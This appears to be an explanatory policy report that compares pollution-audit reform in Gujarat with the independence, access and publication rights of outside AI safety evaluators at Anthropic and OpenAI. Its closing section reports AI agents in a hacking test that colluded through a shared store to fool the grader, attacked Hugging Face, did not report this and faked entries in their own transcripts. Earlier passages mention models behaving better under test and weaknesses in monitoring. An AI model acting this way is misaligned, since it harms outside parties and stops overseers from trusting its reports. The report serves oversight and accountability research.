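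Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the longer account that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote for a research funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business, saying they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

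The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
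- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also re-checked a sample of plants that had stayed in the old system to find out how honest its audits were. Auditors in that system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure would look compliant without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. Under the new arrangement, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

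In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked both for plants that had chosen them and for plants that had not. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found it 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants that had not chosen it, so the change in reporting did not come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the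 researchers had good reason to think those readings were real.

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The best clue is that reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that auditors had still been underreporting it in the first year, even though the plants no longer chose or paid them. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't choose the auditor either. Under this system, plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price.

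### How far AI resembles a textile mill

The finding about firms that worked under both systems probably applies best to AI. The same people gave different reports when their incentives changed, so the honesty of an evaluator's staff is only part of what matters. Gujarat's old system already required licences, degrees and rotation, which suggests that professional standards alone are not enough.

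The re-checks are harder to copy. An engineer can go back to a chimney and find out who was right. An AI evaluator can sometimes do the same, for example by rerunning a hacking test on the same model with the same settings. But no instrument can measure whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, or how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it was run. An accuracy bonus might therefore push AI evaluators towards questions that someone can check, and away from some of the most important ones.

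Making evaluators independent wouldn't solve every measurement problem. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters only on the day of the visit. AI evaluators similarly worry that a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test.

Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to take the same readings. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. Many specialise, so a lottery could waste time by assigning biologists to test a model's hacking skills. Duflo and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books.

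The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluations is legal. A court order required Gujarat's plants to submit audits, and the pollution board could close them or cut off their electricity. The board used these powers, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. An AI evaluator with guaranteed pay would still need the company's permission to begin, and an honest report might go to readers with no power to act on it.

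### The evaluators and their ties

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is the most debated evaluator. CNBC reported in October 2026 that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. It is funded by donors and was growing fast. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

CNBC describes Apollo Research and Transluce, two other evaluators that the leading developers have turned to, as small too. Like most evaluators, Transluce is a nonprofit. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Vals AI, by contrast, is a for-profit startup that tests how well models do work in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Accenture, the consulting company, is far larger than any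 of them.

METR once publicly asked people not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. The companies had also given it computing credits.

By 2026 METR was publishing much more, and it said it took no payment from AI companies or their executives. According to CNBC, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the Hugging Face assessment without payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI still chose METR for the job, and a company keeps that power over an evaluator even when the evaluator refuses a fee.

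METR has disclosed other ties to the companies, in statements quoted by NPR. It says its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

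Some critics consider these ties disqualifying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Olson writes that sceptics rule METR out as an evaluator of Anthropic's competitors. In these reports, critics object to METR's connections but don't point to a particular finding it got wrong. The objection can still have merit without such an example. In Gujarat, people already distrusted the audits before repeat measurements showed how many readings were false.

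It isn't obvious which way METR's ties would bias it. METR staff with friends at Anthropic might be more lenient with the company, and perhaps harsher with OpenAI. Donors who worry about AI catastrophes might prefer alarming results. A rival has reason to worry about harsh evaluations, but lenient ones should concern the public more.

Avoiding all personal ties may also be impossible. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will usually have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against any past connection could leave the evaluation to people who don't understand the systems.

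Evaluators who take no money still depend on what the company allows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

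### Anthropic hires Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised embedded evaluators, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. The announcement doesn't separate fees from other spending.

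Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and openly acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement. It wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes this admission its main point. Anthropic argued that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system. That is a reasonable defence of paying an evaluator itself, since no pool existed, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Accenture.

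Accenture already had a commercial relationship with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The group's purpose is to get more businesses to use Anthropic's products. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales that another part of Accenture is trying to make. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic didn't reply and Accenture referred it to the press releases.

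On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times reports, the signatories set three minimum conditions for an evaluator:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with these companies.
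- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

Faculty meets the first condition, since it belongs to Accenture. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it breaks the third, leaving aside the chance of a renewed contract. The problem is the second, because a joint business group with the company under examination looks very much like the kind of tie the signatories had in mind. US law already restricts a similar tie in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits what other services an auditor can sell to a company whose accounts it checks.

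Accenture's size might be some protection, because it can afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fees, while a small startup could go bankrupt if it lost its one big client. But a large consultancy also has more to sell, so it matters a great deal how well Faculty's staff are insulated from Accenture's sales targets. Neither company had explained this publicly by the end of September.

The letter's conditions are also weaker than the arrangement in Gujarat. They would allow Anthropic to choose its own evaluator and pay it a flat fee, as long as the two had no other business with each other. That would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator known to be lenient could still win more contracts than a strict one.

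Anthropic has at least avoided relying on one evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the company's agreement with Accenture is non-exclusive and that it planned to name other evaluators within weeks. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic intends to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, and that METR and other organisations may try parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. OpenAI was further behind. In an October post quoted by CNBC, it said it was still finalising contracts with its outside assessors.

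### What the rules require

In the autumn of 2026, an AI developer in the United States was mostly free to choose its own evaluator. NPR reported around the start of October that no law required developers to use third-party evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

The White House Accord of 29 September did little to change how outside evaluators are chosen and paid. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. CNBC noted that it did not settle who would fund the evaluators or whom they would report to. If Anthropic said that Faculty satisfies the pledge and the signatories of the open letter disagreed, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

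California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. One sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", which check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Legislators in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar schemes.

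The federal FRONTIER Act contains the same idea. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July, but Congress had not passed it by October. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, proposed verification organisations in 2025 and wants the government to license them to test AI companies. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff".

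He is probably right about that, but a licence may not prevent it. Fathom describes its scheme as a marketplace. If companies can choose and pay their own licensed organisation, the scheme will resemble Gujarat before 2009, when every auditor had a certificate and could lose it for lying. Those auditors lied anyway, because factories preferred lenient auditors and the board had little independent evidence of who was lying. A registry can usefully show the public who the auditors are, but it has the same limit because it doesn't change who picks them.

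### Four remedies and their costs

Most proposals for making evaluators more independent use one or more of four devices.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The evaluator's reliance on one client's fee | A levy on developers or a budget from the state, and someone to run the pool | The company may still choose the evaluator and control its access |
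| Assignment by an outside body | The company's power to shop for a lenient evaluator | Poor matches, and time for each newcomer to learn the company's systems | The shortage of qualified evaluators |
| Accreditation | Unqualified evaluators | Licence fees, staff to check the work, and delays for new evaluators | Competition to be the most lenient licensed evaluator |
| Public evaluators | Reliance on any company for income | Taxes, and salaries that can compete with those of AI companies | Political pressure, and dependence on access unless a law requires it |

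Funding is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, more than fourteen times what METR received in contributions in 2024. A modest levy on the largest developers could pay for several organisations of METR's size. The difficulty is making the levy compulsory. If a company could stop paying when it disliked a report, it would still have indirect power over its evaluators. The Gujarat researchers suggested charging the factories and making non-payment an offence in itself, and an AI levy would need a law that does the same.

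In Gujarat, proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year than the old ones, and the re-checks cost about $180, according to Duflo and colleagues. They put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including some of the factories' own spending on pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative and say they can't rule out that society gained nothing overall. The uncertainty is much greater for AI, because nobody knows how to put a dollar value on a disaster that an evaluator helped to prevent.

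Having an outside body assign evaluators would strain time and goodwill more than budgets. Companies would object to giving strangers access to their most sensitive systems, and some evaluators would be a bad fit. A public body could reduce both problems by keeping a short list of vetted evaluators for each specialty, drawing from it at random, and making each appointment last several years. The company would still pay, but it couldn't dismiss the evaluator early. In finance, even the weaker requirement that companies rotate their auditors has met resistance. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress left it out of the law.

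Accreditation costs little if the accrediting body only inspects evaluators' qualifications, but the Gujarat results suggest that this achieves little. It is more useful, and more expensive, if the body repeats some of the evaluators' work. Repeating the work is awkward with frontier models because the second team needs the same access as the first, and the company may have changed the model by then. The company could keep a copy of the tested version for the second team.

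Public evaluators seem the best way to avoid a conflict of interest, since a civil servant's salary doesn't depend on pleasing Anthropic. But more government scrutiny may not change what companies do. In Gujarat, alongside the audit reform, the researchers more than doubled government inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board sent those plants more than twice as many legal notices, yet their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. In their preliminary analysis, the researchers suggested that the board may already have known who the worst polluters were, and that a notice was still several steps away from a costly penalty. More government testers might similarly produce more warnings about AI models without much effect, unless someone can act on them.

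Of the four, assignment by an outside body deals most directly with the problem in Gujarat. It works best with pooled funding, because a fixed fee from a pool leaves the company no bargaining power. No AI developer had accepted such an arrangement by October 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic could run a rough test, since it plans to use evaluators with different sources of money. It could give Faculty and METR the same question and the same access, and let each publish its answer before seeing the other's. One pair of reports wouldn't prove much, but if the paid evaluator were consistently gentler over several models, there would be a strong case for no longer letting companies choose their evaluators.

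## What outside evaluators may see and publish

In 2025, AI companies mostly decided what outside evaluators could see and publish. This control can cause even an independent evaluator to miss a problem, or keep the public from hearing about one it finds. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. It reported on their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant".

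Testing a model only through its answers is also less informative if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need "white-box access", which lets them examine the model's internal workings too.

Companies can keep more or less control over what evaluators publish. Suppose evaluators at Larkspur, the fictional company from earlier, find that managers cut a two-week safety test to three days to meet a launch date. If Larkspur must approve the report, it can keep the finding from being published. If it can withhold only non-public facts, the evaluators could still write that the testing was inadequate, but readers would have to take their word for it. If Larkspur can remove only what falls into categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and trade secrets, the finding would probably stay in the report.

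The participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR agreed that the companies would approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report itself.

### The September pledges and the October talks

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's matching promise of "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

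OpenAI gave more detail on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up, whether training rewarded deception, and whether staff had followed the safety case's conditions. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Such delays are normal in computer security, where announcing a weakness too early helps attackers.

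As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company staff watch embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

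Some of this conflict is hard to avoid, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a company rewards a model during training might help a rival copy the model, and might also explain why the model learned to cheat.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company defined "confidential" broadly enough, it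 could remove most of what makes a report informative and still truthfully say that it doesn't approve whole reports.

There was also a recent exception to what OpenAI describes as its standard practice. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to look for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The two evaluators saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. An escort accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with OpenAI's redactions. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redacted material. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

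The talks with Anthropic seemed to move faster. One person told Reuters that the talks had changed by 8 October. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The next day Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company also encouraged staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment. That might be as valuable as the system access,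 because staff can mention things the evaluators wouldn't have known to search for.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture (the model's design) from METR. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic fears that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other AI companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. As a further precaution, METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot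 see the embedded team's work.

METR could already publish criticism of Anthropic before this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. In that review METR was responding to an argument Anthropic had written, whereas the October agreement lets METR report on incidents and practices that Anthropic might have preferred not to discuss.

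No other evaluator had these rights in October. Anthropic was setting up three tiers of access:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators at the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still make redactions, which they may dispute publicly.
- METR's tier adds the employee-like access.

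SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, was at the lowest tier. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So a month after Amodei promised publication without editorial control, Anthropic was keeping that promise for METR but not for Faculty, the first embedded evaluator it had named.

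### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Evaluators may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

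Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length, and Apollo's are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. OpenAI wants Apollo to assess four claims:

- Its training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
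- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

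The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns from talking to employees. It can publish this information only if OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal confirmation that the information is true, or if Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report it. If Apollo can't verify the claim and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

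This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a published report. But OpenAI also keeps a list of approved contacts. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with an embarrassing story would have to assume that OpenAI would find out who told Apollo.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities within the run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. They have also preliminarily agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but as of November they had not settled the scope of that assessment.

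Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will use its methods to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

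The table compares the main terms that the companies and press reports had described by late November 2026.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and SecureBio | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI's other assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | What Anthropic provides for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | METR: checkpoints and records from one training run. Transluce: selected models and alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals |
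| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not described | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Transluce: approved researchers. METR and Goodfire: not described |
| Duration | No end date reported | Until the review ends, with wider access possible later | Four months | Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned. METR and Goodfire: not described |
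| Control of scope | METR can cover risks, incidents and practices | Narrow investigations | Four agreed claims | Agreed with OpenAI; METR sets priorities within its training run |
| Publication | No company veto | Only with Anthropic's approval | Two reports; information from staff needs attestation or independent proof | Transluce: nothing on internal-only models. Goodfire: selected findings |
| Redaction | Fixed categories; METR can object publicly | Anthropic approves the whole text | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |

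### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She also complained that none of them can read Slack, where staff message each other. Slack would show evaluators what staff write when they aren't preparing answers for them.

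Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine contrasts this with METR's view, published in October, that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

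Mowshowitz's most serious criticism is that none of the four is assigned to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he thinks is an embedded evaluator's primary job. OpenAI's September document had included a version of this check, covering whether teams followed the conditions of their safety cases. The company seems to have dropped or postponed it, even though only an insider can do it.

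Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni may well be angry with OpenAI, but his account fits the terms it later announced.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can use the attestation process for things they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

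The critics are right that the programme falls short of the promised employee-like access, since an employee doesn't usually need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI defended the programme in its reply without really claiming that it provides such access, and instead linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which calls for much less. The agreements are still a large improvement on what outside testers had in 2025. Mowshowitz reported that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who called METR's scope extremely narrow, also thought the projects were a reasonable first step, and Mowshowitz agreed.

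### Objections to Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to what Amodei promised, but it also has weaknesses. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that employee-level access means an employee-level volume of documents, so a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up. He also thought that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision weakened its case, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

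John Strand, who owns a security company, called the same agreement the best news he had seen all week. He and Krell disagree less than it seems, since Krell also preferred the agreement to nothing. A team of six can investigate a few questions thoroughly. Readers may treat METR's silence on everything else as approval, so its reports should state clearly what the team did not examine.

The three withheld categories are also a problem, although Anthropic has a reason for each. Of the three, architecture probably matters most for safety. Many current checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A new design that let the model do more reasoning in numbers nobody can read would weaken those checks, and METR might see the effect without learning the cause. Anthropic says it will share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but it would make that judgment itself.

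Legally privileged messages might contain frank accounts of an incident, since companies tend to call their lawyers when something goes wrong. If Anthropic showed them to METR, though, people suing the company could find it easier to demand them too. Customer data would help an evaluator estimate how often people misuse Claude, but those customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations. As a compromise, Anthropic's staff could run METR's searches on the data and report only the totals, though METR would have to trust the totals.

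The tiers also give SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Clubic reports that newer partners start with fewer rights while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is a sensible precaution with partners it doesn't know, but Anthropic could reduce the pressure on them by publishing the conditions for moving up a tier and letting an outside body decide who meets them.

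Between the agreement and 23 November, METR published two reviews of Anthropic, dated 20 October and 5 November, each assessing one section of the company's August risk report. NPR reports that one account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern among people who work on AI safety. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in the same way before October, so these reviews don't show how well the new right to report on incidents and practices works.

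### How much confidence each arrangement can support

Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, ranging from relying heavily on the company's word to ruling out serious deception. These levels provide a rough way to compare the agreements.

METR's agreement with Anthropic could support the second level, which requires a closer look at how the whole company manages risk, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models and lets METR compare what managers say with internal records. Whether it reaches that level depends on how much six people manage to check. SecureBio's review fits the lowest level, because it concerns a chapter that Anthropic wrote and Anthropic can stop the review from being published. A favourable review under those terms would deserve less weight than the same review from METR, since readers couldn't be sure an unfavourable one would have been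 published.

OpenAI's agreements are harder to place because they combine deep access with narrow questions. Apollo may produce better evidence than the lowest level requires about whether models subvert their developers' intentions, but it won't learn much about whether OpenAI's managers act on warnings. METR's assessment is similarly limited to one training run, and Transluce's first assessment to one set of tests. Even together, these first assessments don't amount to an audit of the company, because nobody is assigned to examine how it makes decisions. Transluce's second assessment might begin to do that in 2027. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it offers the public little assurance if most of the findings stay inside the company.

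None of these arrangements is close to the highest level. Someone at Anthropic who wanted to hide something could discuss it through a lawyer or in person, and OpenAI chooses which models and staff its assessors see.

It will take a while to find out what OpenAI's assessors can publish in practice. If they started on the day of the announcement, Transluce would finish its first assessment at the end of December and Apollo in mid-March 2027.

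### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how such terms affect results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist, describes how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. It also describes in unusual detail how the three investigators worked and what they couldn't find out.

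On 29 July the three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that helped in less obvious ways. On the last visit OpenAI supplied a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. In all, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts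 and 1.2 million message board entries, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra time allowed the evaluators to correct at least one important mistake. Wijk and colleagues explain that they had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had given assignments to many of the others. If they had written their report after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood who was organising the work.

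The events began with a test called ExploitGym, which asks AI agents to break into software using a specific weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about how to fool the program that graded the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to look for clues about how the grading worked.

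The agents often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered telling OpenAI about the coordination, and none that did.

The researchers also found that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked entries, which was awkward because the investigation relied on transcripts. The fakes they found were all small, obvious experiments, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. To check whether any transcripts were missing, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95%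 of the relevant activity. This is good evidence that they had nearly all the right agents, though it can't rule out subtle fakes within the transcripts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the three researchers could not read them all. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

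The researchers thought a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. That seems right, but using AI left some findings less certain than others. The researchers could check the number of messages against the board itself. Their account of the agents' motives deserves more caution because it depends more on AI summaries and selected quotations.

Under the agreed scope, the researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the extent of the security breach. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the researchers didn't investigate either. They also couldn't run the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Readers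 can therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

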